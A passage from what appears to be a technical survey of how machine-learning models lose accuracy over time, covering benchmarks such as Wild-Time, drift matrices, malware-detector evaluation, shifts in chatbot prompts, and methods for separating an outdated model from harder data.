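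| Task | Years covered | Score within the training period | Score on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female, from a yearbook portrait | 1930–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use, from a satellite image | 2002–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days, from medical codes | 2008–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital, from medical codes (AUC) | 2008–2019 | 90.9% | 72.9% |
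| News category, from a HuffPost headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Subject of a research paper, from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% |

All the scores are accuracies except the one for deaths, which is AUC. Few patients die, so a model could be highly accurate by predicting that everyone survives. AUC avoids this problem by measuring the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so guessing scores 50%.

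Performance fell on every task, by 4 to 18.5 points. The abstract of *Wild-Time* reports an average drop of 20%, but the six drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score.

On satellite images and hospital records, performance got worse as more time passed. On the portraits it went up and down, and the models did better on students from 1991 to 1996 than on students from 1981 to 1986. Fashions may have moved back towards those of the training years, or the earlier portraits may be harder to label. Either way, the number of years since training is a poor measure of how far the data have drifted.

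Yao and colleagues trained each model three times from different random starting points. For deaths in hospital, the standard deviation across the three runs was 0.6 points for in-period scores and 9.0 points for scores on data from a few years later. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but this is good evidence for premise 3, because performance fell by different amounts even in models with the same design and training data.

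In a second protocol, the researchers train the model on one period after another, as a developer who keeps updating a model would. After each update, they test it on the periods that follow, such as the next ten years of portraits or the next three years of headlines. Most of the findings were the same under both protocols.

Yao and colleagues also compared ordinary training with twelve methods that might help a model cope with change. Some update the model period by period while limiting how much it forgets. Others look for patterns that hold in every training period, start by training on unlabeled images, or average several versions of the model. No method was consistently better than ordinary training. On the portraits, the best one raised accuracy on later data from 79.5% to 84.3%, still far below the 98% accuracy within the training period. On the satellite images, none helped, and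 most lowered accuracy on later data by several points.

On research papers from the training period, ordinary training scored 53.8% and simple year-by-year updating scored 51.4%. On later papers the order reversed, with ordinary training at 45.9% and year-by-year updating at 50.3%. Choosing between the two models by their in-period scores would therefore have meant choosing the one that did worse on later papers. Yao and colleagues explain that year-by-year updating tilts a model towards the most recent years, which helps when change is gradual.

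*Wild-Time* shows that large falls happen with real data, but not how common they are among models in use, because Yao and colleagues selected datasets that showed them. They required a substantial and gradual drop in performance, and they placed the dividing date where the gap was largest. They left out a weather dataset, in which the task was to predict the level of rain or snow from 123 measurements, because it showed hardly any drift. A model trained on earlier months scored 46.1% on the later ones, and one trained on all the months scored 47.6%. They also left out a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, because its drop was sudden. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.36 for a model trained on earlier years and 0.72 for one trained on all years.

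### The temporal drift matrix

A single dividing date gives a single before-and-after comparison, and the result may depend on the date. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, instead used every possible date and arranged the results in a table that they call a temporal drift matrix. They split the data into periods and trained a separate copy of the model up to the end of each one. Every entry in the matrix is then

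M_ij = performance of the model trained on all data through period i, tested on period j

Here is an invented example with three years.

| | Tested on 2010 | Tested on 2011 | Tested on 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained through 2010 | 90% | 85% | 78% |
| Trained through 2011 | 91% | 92% | 86% |
| Trained through 2012 | 90% | 92% | 93% |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the in-period scores of 90%, 92% and 93%, each measured on held-out items from the last year of that copy's training data. The entries above the diagonal, where j is greater than i, are scores on later years. The copy trained through 2010 scored 85% on items from 2011 and 78% on items from 2012. The entries below the diagonal show whether a copy with newer training data still handles older material.

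Each row shows how one copy performs as it ages, and each column compares copies of different ages on the same test data. In the 2012 column, a two-year-old copy was 15 points behind an up-to-date one. The up-to-date copy has also had more training data, which may account for part of its lead.

Holzinger and Colletti reduce each matrix to two scores. The in-period score is the average of the diagonal, and the future score is the average of all entries with j greater than i. The decay is the in-period score minus the future score. In the example, the in-period score is 91.7% and the future score is 83.0%, so the decay is 8.7 points. For measures where lower is better, such as error, they reverse the subtraction so that a larger decay always means a larger drop in performance.

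### Portraits, reviews and research papers

Holzinger and Colletti computed these matrices for three datasets. Their portraits come from the same yearbook collection that Yao and colleagues used, but go back to 1905 and cover 104 yearly periods. They trained twelve networks on the portraits, using four types at three sizes each. They also tested nine pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn an image or a text into a list of numbers. Other developers had already trained these encoders on large general collections. Holzinger and Colletti kept them frozen, meaning unchanged, and trained only a simple classifier on their output.

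Holzinger and Colletti's main finding is that the models that scored best within the training period lost the most after it. On the portraits, the best in-period scores came from convolutional networks, which combine small local patterns and recognize them wherever they appear in an image. The largest of these networks lost 13.7 points. The frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points, and the smallest multilayer perceptron, a basic network with no built-in information about where pixels lie, lost 7.1. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that a network good at picking out sharp details learns details that belong to one era. When they mapped which pixels mattered most, a convolutional network trained through 1970 relied on small areas around the eyes, while the perceptron relied on pixels spread over the whole picture.

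The convolutional networks lost the most points, but they were not the worst choice. In the table below, each in-period score is the future score plus the decay. The table also compares each model's decay with its lead over guessing, which gets about 50% here.

| Model | In-period accuracy | Accuracy on later years | Points lost | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
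| ConvNeXt-S, frozen encoder | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| Small multilayer perceptron | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen encoder | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

The large convolutional network had the highest future accuracy of all 21 models. The perceptron and DINOv3-S lost few points, partly because their accuracy was low to begin with, but they lost a larger share of their lead over guessing. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust later. That is true when robustness is measured by points lost, but the model that scored best in the training period was still the most accurate on average over the whole century.

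The change in accuracy also varied a good deal between training dates. Among models trained through 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on average and the convolutional networks 16.7, the reverse of the overall pattern. The rankings of some models also changed. CLIP-B32, a frozen encoder, scored 94.3% in 1944 compared with 87.9% for the largest perceptron, but 69.9% compared with 74.6% on later years. Models trained through 1978 mostly did better on later portraits than on those of 1978, by 5.3 points on average for the convolutional networks. The overall averages also include models trained on 1905 alone. Their in-period accuracies are all multiples of ten, which suggests that the test contained only a few portraits, and their later accuracies are close to 50%.

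Holzinger and Colletti also plotted accuracy against the number of years between training and testing. The curves for the different types of network start far apart, then converge and cross at the longest gaps. The collection ends in 2013, so a gap of 90 years is possible only for models whose training data end in the early 1920s or before. Those models were trained on few portraits, so we can infer little from the far end of each curve about how a well-trained model's accuracy would change, or whether its early lead would disappear.

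The task for the second dataset was to predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text. Holzinger and Colletti sampled 300,000 reviews from 2014 to 2023 and grouped them by half-year. Most reviewers give five stars, so the researchers computed the average squared error separately for each rating and averaged the five results.

A small recurrent network, which reads a review word by word, had the lowest in-period error, 0.68. Its error rose by 0.116 on later reviews. The error of a simple network that averages all the words, ignoring their order, rose by 0.075 from 0.77. The error of the frozen encoder DeBERTa-v3 rose least, by 0.043 from 0.81. The model with the lowest in-period error again had the largest increase, but its later error of 0.80 was lower than the word-averaging network's 0.84 and DeBERTa-v3's 0.85.

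The ranking did change for models with the oldest training data. When trained on data from the first half of 2014, the recurrent network had a lower in-period error than the largest word-averaging network (0.79 versus 0.84) but a higher error on later reviews (1.07 versus 0.97). In-period scores were therefore not enough to choose between the two designs, because the better choice depended on how long the model would be used without retraining.

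Performance changed much less on the research papers. The models sorted papers from 2000–2025 into seven subject areas using their titles and abstracts, and were scored by AUC averaged over the areas. The networks trained for this task scored between 97% and 98% on papers from the training period (in-period) and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points on later ones. Most of the frozen encoders lost a similar amount, but DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5 points and ELECTRA, another encoder, lost 7.3. These two also had the lowest in-period scores, so the best models did not fall fastest here. DeBERTa-v3 was the steadiest model on Amazon reviews but nearly the least steady on research papers, so a buyer can't assume that a model that is robust over time on one task will be robust on another.

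The text models probably look more robust than they would have been in practice, because all of them receive their words through RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019. A network "trained through 2008" on research papers therefore builds on an encoder trained on much newer text, which a real model from 2008 could not have done. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the small losses on research papers partly to the fact that the encoder had already learned the vocabulary. The effects of a network's design and size are also hard to separate, because on the portraits the smallest version of several designs lost less performance than the larger ones.

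### Malware

Hairstyles and the wording of reviews change for reasons unrelated to any classifier, but malware authors rewrite their programs to get past detectors. Legitimate apps also change as the operating system develops, so malware authors don't cause all the drift in malware detection.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that researchers' testing methods had inflated the scores of published Android malware detectors, which were as high as 0.99 out of 1. They retested three detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. The first, DREBIN, is a linear classifier that uses features such as an app's permissions. The second, MaMaDroid, models the order in which an app calls system functions, and the third is a deep neural network that uses DREBIN's features.

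The score in these tests is F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malware, and recall, the share of malware that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers commonly tested malware detectors by ten-fold cross-validation. They shuffled all the apps, divided them into ten parts, and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Shuffling puts apps from 2016 into the training data for a test on apps from 2014. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs, so a detector trained on one member can often recognize the rest, whereas in actual use it would face new families that were not in its training data.

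Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three rules for a realistic test:

- Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
- The malware and the legitimate apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the system functions available at the time.
- The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use. They settled on 10%, after finding estimates for Android between 6% and 18.8%.

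The table shows the F1 scores when both training and test data contained 10% malware.

| How the researchers tested | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malware and legitimate apps from different dates | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules, trained on 2014 and tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

DREBIN scored 0.91 in a shuffled test, which overstated its performance in use (0.58). The difference doesn't show how much a single detector declined from its first month to its last, because cross-validation trains different copies of the detector on different data.

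A high share of malware can hide drift completely. When Pendlebury and colleagues kept the data in the correct time order but used 90% malware in training and testing, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96. A program that flags every app as malware would have an F1 of 0.95 on such a test, because its precision would be 0.9 and its recall 1. With 10% malware, the same program would score only 0.18.

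To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time, or AUT. They compute a detector's score f separately for each of N test periods, usually months, and take the area under the resulting curve, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

If a detector scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months, the averages of neighboring months are 0.7 and 0.5, and its AUT is the mean of those averages, 0.6. Over the 24 months of 2015 and 2016, the AUT of the F1 score was 0.64 for the deep network, 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid.

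AUT measures average performance over time, although Pendlebury and colleagues describe it as a measure of robustness to decay. A detector that stays at 0.6 has the same AUT as one that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3. The average may be what someone needs to know if they plan to run a detector for two years without retraining it. But it doesn't show which of the two detectors is about to become useless, so the monthly scores are worth publishing alongside it.

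This experiment provides some of the best support for premise 3. Judged by the highest scores in the original papers, MaMaDroid was the best of the three detectors, but it came last by a wide margin in the realistic test. DREBIN and the deep network scored about the same in cross-validation with a realistic share of malware. When they were tested in chronological order, DREBIN did better for the first few months, but the deep network did better over the two years as a whole. The right detector for a company to buy therefore depended on how often it could retrain, which no shuffled test could have shown.

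Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, repeated the work on 259,230 Android apps, training on data from 2014 and testing on data up to the end of 2018. They again found that unrealistic testing can hide a loss of up to half of a detector's performance, and that detectors need regular retraining to stay stable. Drift was less pronounced for malicious Windows programs and PDF files. The presence of an adversary therefore does not by itself determine how fast a detector's performance falls, and results for Android can't be assumed to apply to other kinds of malware.

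### What people ask chatbots

The models described so far each do one narrow task, but people can ask a chatbot for almost anything, and their requests also change over time. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this change in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework called LENS. Their data come from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote. Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 opening prompts in English and divided them by date into twelve equal parts, which they call months.

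The main measure of the shift between earlier and later prompts was MAUVE, one of several used. A language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content. MAUVE then groups similar prompts and compares how often each group occurs in two samples. A value near 1 means the samples have nearly the same mix, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. Pairs of random samples averaged 0.96, while earlier prompts compared with later ones averaged 0.54. A measure based on shared words and phrases also showed a clear shift. Perplexity, which reflects how poorly a language model predicts a text, hardly differed from its value for random samples, so the apparent amount of drift depends on the measure.

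Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of earlier and later prompts. The later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions, while the earlier ones were more casual. These pairs exaggerate the average difference, because they had picked prompts typical of the old data and untypical in the new. Even so, the MAUVE values support premise 2 over about a year. The coding sessions behind *RealClawBench*, however, had changed little between its two periods.

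Seegmiller and Preum then measured how this shift affects performance. They took three open language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and trained one copy of each on 10,000 prompts and answers from earlier months. They trained a second copy of each on the same number from all months up to and including the test month. Both copies answered the same 100 new prompts from the test month, and GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judged which answer was better.

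Across 64 combinations of training and test months, the copies with older data lost 44% of these comparisons, won 37% and tied most of the rest. Excluding ties, they won about 46%, where 50% would mean no difference. The disadvantage tended to grow with the gap in time. One model trained on data through month 3 lost 53% of its comparisons in month 7 and won about 30%. The larger model from the same family did no better than the smaller one.

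These figures are much milder than the "73% average loss" in the paper's abstract, which is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy, averaged over three kinds of shift. Losses were far smaller for shifts over time than for the other two kinds. Copies trained on prompts from one group of users lost 87% of comparisons when tested on another group, and copies trained on prompts from one region lost 88% when tested on another.

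The size of the shift was also a poor predictor of how much performance fell. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different months (MAUVE scores of 0.61 and 0.54), yet the loss rate was twice as high across user groups. An operator who monitors only how far the prompts have shifted could therefore badly misjudge the drop in performance. The design may explain part of the contrast, since the two copies in the time experiment could share training data from the earlier months, while the copies for different user groups could not.

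The result for time has other possible explanations too. The answers in WildChat came from various OpenAI models, so a copy trained on newer data may have learned from better answers as well as more relevant prompts. The experiment also compares each model with an up-to-date one, so it measures how far a model falls behind without retraining. A model can lose more of these comparisons because the up-to-date model has improved, even if its own answers are as good as they were at release.

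## Separating an outdated model from harder data

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 72% over five years. The model may be out of date, or the newer cases may be harder for any model, even one trained on recent data. Retraining helps only if the model is out of date, and a drop that would occur in any model is not evidence that this one lacks robustness. Premise 4, that scores on new data show how well a model copes with change, therefore depends on distinguishing these two causes.

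### A second model trained on the new period

Evaluators can check how hard the new items are by training a second model of the same design, called a retrained reference, on data from the new period and testing both models on those items. If the retrained reference does well where the old model fails, the old model is out of date. If both do badly, the items are probably hard.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) used this design for language models because raw scores were unreliable. Their measure, perplexity, is higher the worse a model predicts a text, and it rose in months with longer documents whether or not language had changed. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and a reference model on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both on other documents from those two years. The older model's perplexity was higher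 than the reference's by 6.3% on one news collection, 7.9% on summaries of research papers and 16.0% on a larger news collection. The gap widened as the test documents got newer, and it grew fastest for names and numbers.

The size of the gap also depends on the reference model. For the first news collection, only 6.3% of that model's training text came from the test period, compared with 14.5% for research papers and 34.8% for the larger news collection. Lazaridou and colleagues think this explains why the gap was smallest for the first news collection. A reference model trained on little new text is itself partly out of date, so comparing an old model with it understates how outdated the old model is.

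Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, avoid this problem by training a separate small language model on each year of web text, with the same amount of text for every year. They measure the excess loss, L(s, t) − L(t, t), where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. In all three web collections they tested, covering years from 2013 to as late as 2025, the excess loss was smallest for neighboring years and grew with the distance between them. It was also larger when models were tested on text from after their training year than on text from before it. Because each model is compared with the one trained on the test year, a year of difficult text can't produce this pattern by itself, so the results are good evidence that language models go out of date.

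### The transfer ratio

For classifiers, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, turn the comparison into a ratio. Write A(t, τ) for the accuracy, on data from time τ, of a model trained on data from time t. The temporal transfer ratio is

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

Dividing each entry in Holzinger and Colletti's drift matrix by the diagonal entry in the same column, which is the retrained model's accuracy, separates the effect of an outdated model from that of harder data. For the model whose accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, if a retrained model gets 75% on the new data, the ratio is 72/75 = 0.96. Of the 18 points lost, 15 come from harder data and 3 from the model's age. If the retrained model gets 90%, the ratio is 0.80 and all 18 points come from the model's age. Iovine and colleagues set the ratio to 1 when an old model beats the retrained one.

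They use the ratio to define two further measures. The stability horizon is the longest time h after training at which the ratio is still at least some threshold δ:

SH(t) = max{h ≥ 0 : g(t, t + h) ≥ δ}

The temporal adaptation score is the old model's average accuracy over the next n periods, divided by the average accuracy of the models retrained for each of those periods:

TAS(t) = Σ A(t, t + k) / Σ A(t + k, t + k), summed over k = 1 to n

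Their third measure, the drift horizon, is meant to show when a change in performance becomes noticeable. It adds up how far accuracy has moved from its starting level, after subtracting a small allowance ε each time:

S(h) = max(0, S(h − 1) + |A(t, t + h) − A(t, t)| − ε), with S(0) = 0

The drift horizon is the first h at which S(h) exceeds a limit λ.

In this invented example, a model scores 90% at first, then 84%, 80% and 72% in the next three years. The table compares what the measures would be if either the data had become harder or the model had become outdated, with δ = 0.9, ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.15.

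| | Harder data | Outdated model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of retrained models in years 1, 2 and 3 | 86%, 83%, 75% | 90%, 90%, 90% |
| Transfer ratio in years 1, 2 and 3 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.93, 0.89, 0.80 |
| Stability horizon | At least 3 years | 1 year |
| Temporal adaptation score | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Drift horizon | 3 years | 3 years |

The drift horizon is the same in both columns because its formula uses only the old model's accuracy. It therefore can't separate an outdated model from harder data, which was the purpose of the exercise. The formula also counts changes in either direction, so a rise in accuracy would count as drift. Iovine and colleagues describe the horizon as the point where the drop becomes statistically significant, but they choose the threshold λ themselves and don't calculate how often changes due to chance alone would exceed it.

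### Results on satellite images and portraits

Iovine and colleagues applied all three measures to the satellite images from *Wild-Time*, looking up to six years ahead from each of ten training years. For fine-tuning (here, updating the same model each year), the stability horizon averaged 5.1 years and the drift horizon 6.4 years. They conclude that a fine-tuned model stays acceptable for about five years.

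Iovine and colleagues set a lenient threshold for "acceptable" performance, with δ at 0.6. If a retrained model gets 32.5% of the images right, which was the average in-period accuracy for fine-tuning, the old model counts as stable until its accuracy falls below 19.5%. They also mention 0.9 as a possible threshold, and a stricter threshold can only shorten the horizon.

The average drift horizon of 6.4 years is longer than the six years the study could observe, because the study recorded a 7 whenever the drift horizon had not arrived by year six. Eight of the ten values are 7s, and the other two are 2 and 6. Accuracy therefore passed the limit within six years for only two of the ten training years, and the average is not an estimate of when drift sets in, since most of its values are placeholders. The stability horizon has a milder version of the same problem, because four of its ten values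 are 6, the maximum possible.

Results from other training methods confirm how little the drift horizon measures. A-GEM, a method meant to limit forgetting, fell from 16.2% accuracy within the training period to 6.9% on later years, while fine-tuning fell from 32.5% to 27.1%. A-GEM lost more than half its accuracy, yet its drift horizon was 6.3 years, about the same as fine-tuning's. The drift horizon uses a limit set in percentage points, which a model with low accuracy rarely passes because it has few points to lose. The stability horizon did differ between the two methods, and was 1.7 years for A-GEM.

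The adaptation score has a different weakness because it compares each method with its own retrained versions. Synaptic Intelligence, another method that limits forgetting, had a higher adaptation score than fine-tuning (80.1% versus 75.9%) but slightly lower accuracy on later images (26.8% versus 27.1%). Its score was higher partly because its in-period accuracy was lower. A buyer who wants correct answers should compare methods by their accuracy on the new data and use the score to decide whether retraining is worthwhile.

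Iovine and colleagues describe a model trained on yearbook portraits up to around 1970, whose accuracy fell from about 99% within the training period to 77% afterwards. Because its adaptation score was about 90%, they attribute the drop largely to harder portraits. The score implies that retrained models averaged about 86%. By that reckoning, only 13 of the 22 points lost came from harder portraits, and the other 9 came from the model's age. The score is also high partly because guessing gets about 50% on this task. The old model beat guessing by 27 points and the retrained ones by 36, so its lead over guessing was only three quarters as large as theirs.

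Iovine and colleagues call the retrained model an "oracle" that represents the best achievable performance. But it may do badly because the new period supplied too little training data. They had to cap the ratio at 1 because old models can beat the oracle.

The comparison also requires retraining the model on data from other years. This is practical for a small image classifier, but an outsider can't do it with a language model available only through a company's interface. Thomas and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. On newer material, scores were lower on a task about scientific citations and higher on questions about news. Without retrained versions of the models, nobody can tell how much of either trend comes from the difficulty of the questions.

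### Splitting a loss between inputs and answers

Evaluators who can't retrain a model can still find out what kind of shift lowered its score, provided they have labeled data from both periods. The method extends importance weighting, which estimates the new risk from old results alone. Write ℓ₀(x) for the model's expected loss on input x under the old relationship between inputs and answers, and ℓ₁(x) for its loss under the new one. The change in risk is then

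R₁ − R₀ = Σ [p₁(x) − p₀(x)] ℓ₀(x) + Σ p₁(x) [ℓ₁(x) − ℓ₀(x)]

The first sum changes only the mix of inputs, so it is the covariate part. The second keeps the new mix and changes only the losses, so it is the concept part.

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict who will repay a loan. The figures are invented.

| | Share of applicants, old | Share of applicants, new | Error rate, old | Error rate, new |
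|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80% | 60% | 5% | 10% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 40% | 20% | 30% |

1. The old error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.
2. The new mix with the old error rates gives 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%, so the covariate part is 3 points.
3. The new mix with the new error rates gives 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%, so the concept part is 7 points.

The result depends on the order of the steps. With the old mix and the new error rates, the figure is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%, so changing the error rates first assigns 6 points to the concept part and 4 to the covariate part. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) averages the results over all possible orders, a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. Here it gives 6.5 points to the concept part and 3.5 to the covariate part.

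Even with averaging, an analyst has to choose which factors to list. Zhang and colleagues show that a shift in the inputs and a shift in the answers can produce the same change in performance, so the analyst has to know whether the inputs cause the answers or the answers cause the inputs. In the earlier example of a spreading disease, a cough became a stronger sign of the disease only because the disease was more common, but an analyst who split the change into inputs and answers would report a concept shift. A hospital might then pay for thousands of new labels when correcting for the disease's new frequency would be enough.

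### Comparing only the cases that both periods share

Like importance weighting, the lender's calculation fails for a kind of applicant that the lender never had before, such as gig workers, because they have no old error rate. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, solve this with a method called DISDE. It measures the concept part only on inputs that are reasonably common in both periods. They define a shared distribution S, in which each input has a frequency proportional to

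p₀(x) p₁(x) / [p₀(x) + p₁(x)]

This is zero for any input that is missing from either period. The change in risk then has three parts:

R₁ − R₀ = (E_S[ℓ₀] − R₀) + E_S[ℓ₁ − ℓ₀] + (R₁ − E_S[ℓ₁])

Suppose the lender's new applicants are 50% salaried, 30% self-employed and 20% gig workers, and the model is wrong about 40% of the gig workers. If the other new error rates are the same as in the earlier example, the overall error rate rises from 8% to 22%. The shared distribution is 72% salaried and 28% self-employed, which gives an error rate of 9.2% with the old rates and 15.6% with the new ones. Of the 14-point increase, 1.2 points come from a shift towards harder but familiar applicants, 6.4 from a changed relationship between applicants' features and outcomes, and 6.4 from applicants who were rare or absent before.

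Real inputs have too many features for a table like this, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. With equal numbers of both, they weight each old input by its estimated probability of being new and each new input by its estimated probability of being old. An input that clearly belongs to one period gets little weight, so a few unusual inputs can't dominate the result as they can in ordinary importance weighting.

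"Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift" tests DISDE on shifts with known causes. In one test, a model trained on West Virginia census data to predict who had a job was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Education had been deliberately left out of the inputs, although it affects employment and differs between the states. DISDE attributed 0.8 percentage points of the loss to harder familiar cases, 6.3 to a changed relationship between the inputs and employment, and 1.4 to unfamiliar cases, with standard errors of about a point or less. When education was added and the model was retrained on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, which showed that the relationship had seemed to change because education was missing.

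DISDE distinguishes less clearly between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. DISDE attributed 2.0 points of the loss to harder familiar cases and 5.2 to unfamiliar ones, which would suggest collecting new data. But reweighting the existing data and retraining raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between these two parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

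The split also depends on how the analyst describes the inputs. Cai and colleagues compared satellite images taken before 2013 with those from 2016 on, using each network's own internal features to describe them. With ordinary training, 7.4 points of the loss came from a changed mix of features and almost none from a changed relationship between features and answers. With DANN, a method that trains a network to make old and new images look alike internally, 1.7 points came from the mix and 5.3 from the relationship. Both networks were given the same images, and neither did better on the new ones. DANN had made the features more alike, but they no longer predicted the answers as well.

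DISDE needs only a model's losses and some description of the inputs, so it can work for models available only through an interface. It doesn't replace the retrained reference, because it can't separate new patterns from less predictable data. If errors among self-employed applicants rise from 20% to 30%, their finances may follow new patterns that a retrained model could learn, or their finances may have become less predictable. DISDE counts both as a changed relationship. It also requires a score averaged over items, which rules out the F1 score used for malware detectors.

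### Who loses most

An average drop in performance can hide a much larger drop in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method for finding such groups. The user first sets the smallest group and the smallest drop that would matter. SHIFT then searches part of the data for a group that meets both thresholds and uses the rest to test whether the drop is real. It does this separately for covariate and concept shift. If it finds a group, it tests which variables could explain the drop.

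Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. The model came from an academic hospital, and they tested it at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. They had records from 7,468 patients at the first hospital and 6,515 at the second. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the second hospital's data. If the group was about as large at the first hospital, it accounts for roughly all of the average loss.

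The number of emergency department visits best explained both the covariate shift and the concept shift. Singh and colleagues suspected that the variable's definition had changed and found that the hospitals extracted it differently, so retraining would have adapted the model to a data error. After they corrected the error, SHIFT no longer detected a significant performance loss from covariate shift in any group.

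A variable that SHIFT flags is worth investigating but not proven to be a cause, because SHIFT flags any variable its test fails to rule out, and with little data the test fails to rule out many. SHIFT can also miss affected groups. In simulations with 8,000 items from each of two populations, it detected a concept shift in a small group 56% of the time and a covariate shift 94% of the time.

*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) presents SGShift, a method that keeps the old model and fits the simplest correction that makes it work on the new data. The features in the correction are the ones whose link to the answer has probably changed. For a model that predicts hospitalization with COVID-19, the top feature was respiratory failure, which became a weaker sign of hospitalization after the Omicron variant arrived. This agrees with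 medical findings that Omicron affected the lungs less.

On their three health datasets, Lyu and colleagues recovered 90% of the lost performance with a correction that used fewer than a third of the features, while reweighting for covariate shift recovered at most 15%. They suggest that reweighting did badly because there was too little data for it, so a changed mix of inputs may have caused more of the loss than the 15% suggests.

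### Choosing a remedy

| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| A retrained model does about as badly as the old one | Accept a harder task, or find more informative inputs |
| The loss comes from familiar but difficult inputs that are now more common | Reweight the old training data and retrain |
| The loss comes from inputs that were rare or absent | Collect and label more of those inputs, then retrain |
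| The same inputs now have different answers | Relabel recent cases and retrain, or look for a missing variable |
| One variable explains a loss in one group | Check how the variable is recorded, then consider updating the model for that group only |

Retraining a model for everyone can be worse than a narrower update. Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana, where its AUC was 69.2%. Retraining it for everyone raised this to 73.0%. Updating it only for the group and the demographic variables that SHIFT had identified raised it to 74.8%, although the margins of error overlap. The general update also made predictions worse for some people for whom the original model had performed adequately.

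The recommendation to accept that the task has become harder needs the most caution. A poor score from a retrained model means that this design, with these inputs and this amount of new data, can't do better. A different design might do better, and so might the same design with an extra variable. Adding education, for example, improved the employment model.

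## Language models tested on material from after their training

A language model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Evaluators can compare its scores on material from before and after that date without retraining the model, and many have found lower scores on the newer material. A drop caused by missing knowledge would be good evidence about temporal robustness, but contamination can also cause a drop, because a model that saw the older questions in training scores better on them than its ability warrants. The newer questions may also be harder. For language models, premise 4 therefore depends on separating these three causes.

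Suppose a model can solve 30% of a certain kind of programming problem without having seen them, and has also memorized solutions to a fifth of the problems published before its cutoff. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 30% = 44% on the older problems and 30% on the newer ones. Memorization accounts for the whole 14-point drop, which could be mistaken for a decline in the model's ability to solve new problems.

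Missing knowledge and contamination both lower scores from the model's training cutoff onwards, so we can't tell them apart by the date of a drop. Other comparisons can help, and the table shows roughly what to expect from each.

| Cause of the drop | Would a model with a later cutoff drop later? | Would rewording the older questions shrink the drop? | Would supplying the relevant text shrink it? |
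|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contamination | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Harder questions | No | No | Not necessarily |

### Questions written from the daily news

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on Daily Oracle, a benchmark that turns each day's news into questions. For every day from January 2020 to December 2024, they picked six articles from large American news outlets, three at random and three on the day's biggest topics. A language model wrote four prediction questions from each article, two true-or-false and two multiple-choice. A language model also scored the questions on seven criteria, such as whether anyone could have known the answer before the article appeared, and this filtering left 31,510 questions.

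Dai and colleagues tested models in three settings. In the closed-book setting, a model answers from memory. In the constrained open-book setting, a search program adds five related articles dated before both a chosen date and the day of the answer. In the gold article setting, the model reads the article the question came from, so the task becomes reading comprehension.

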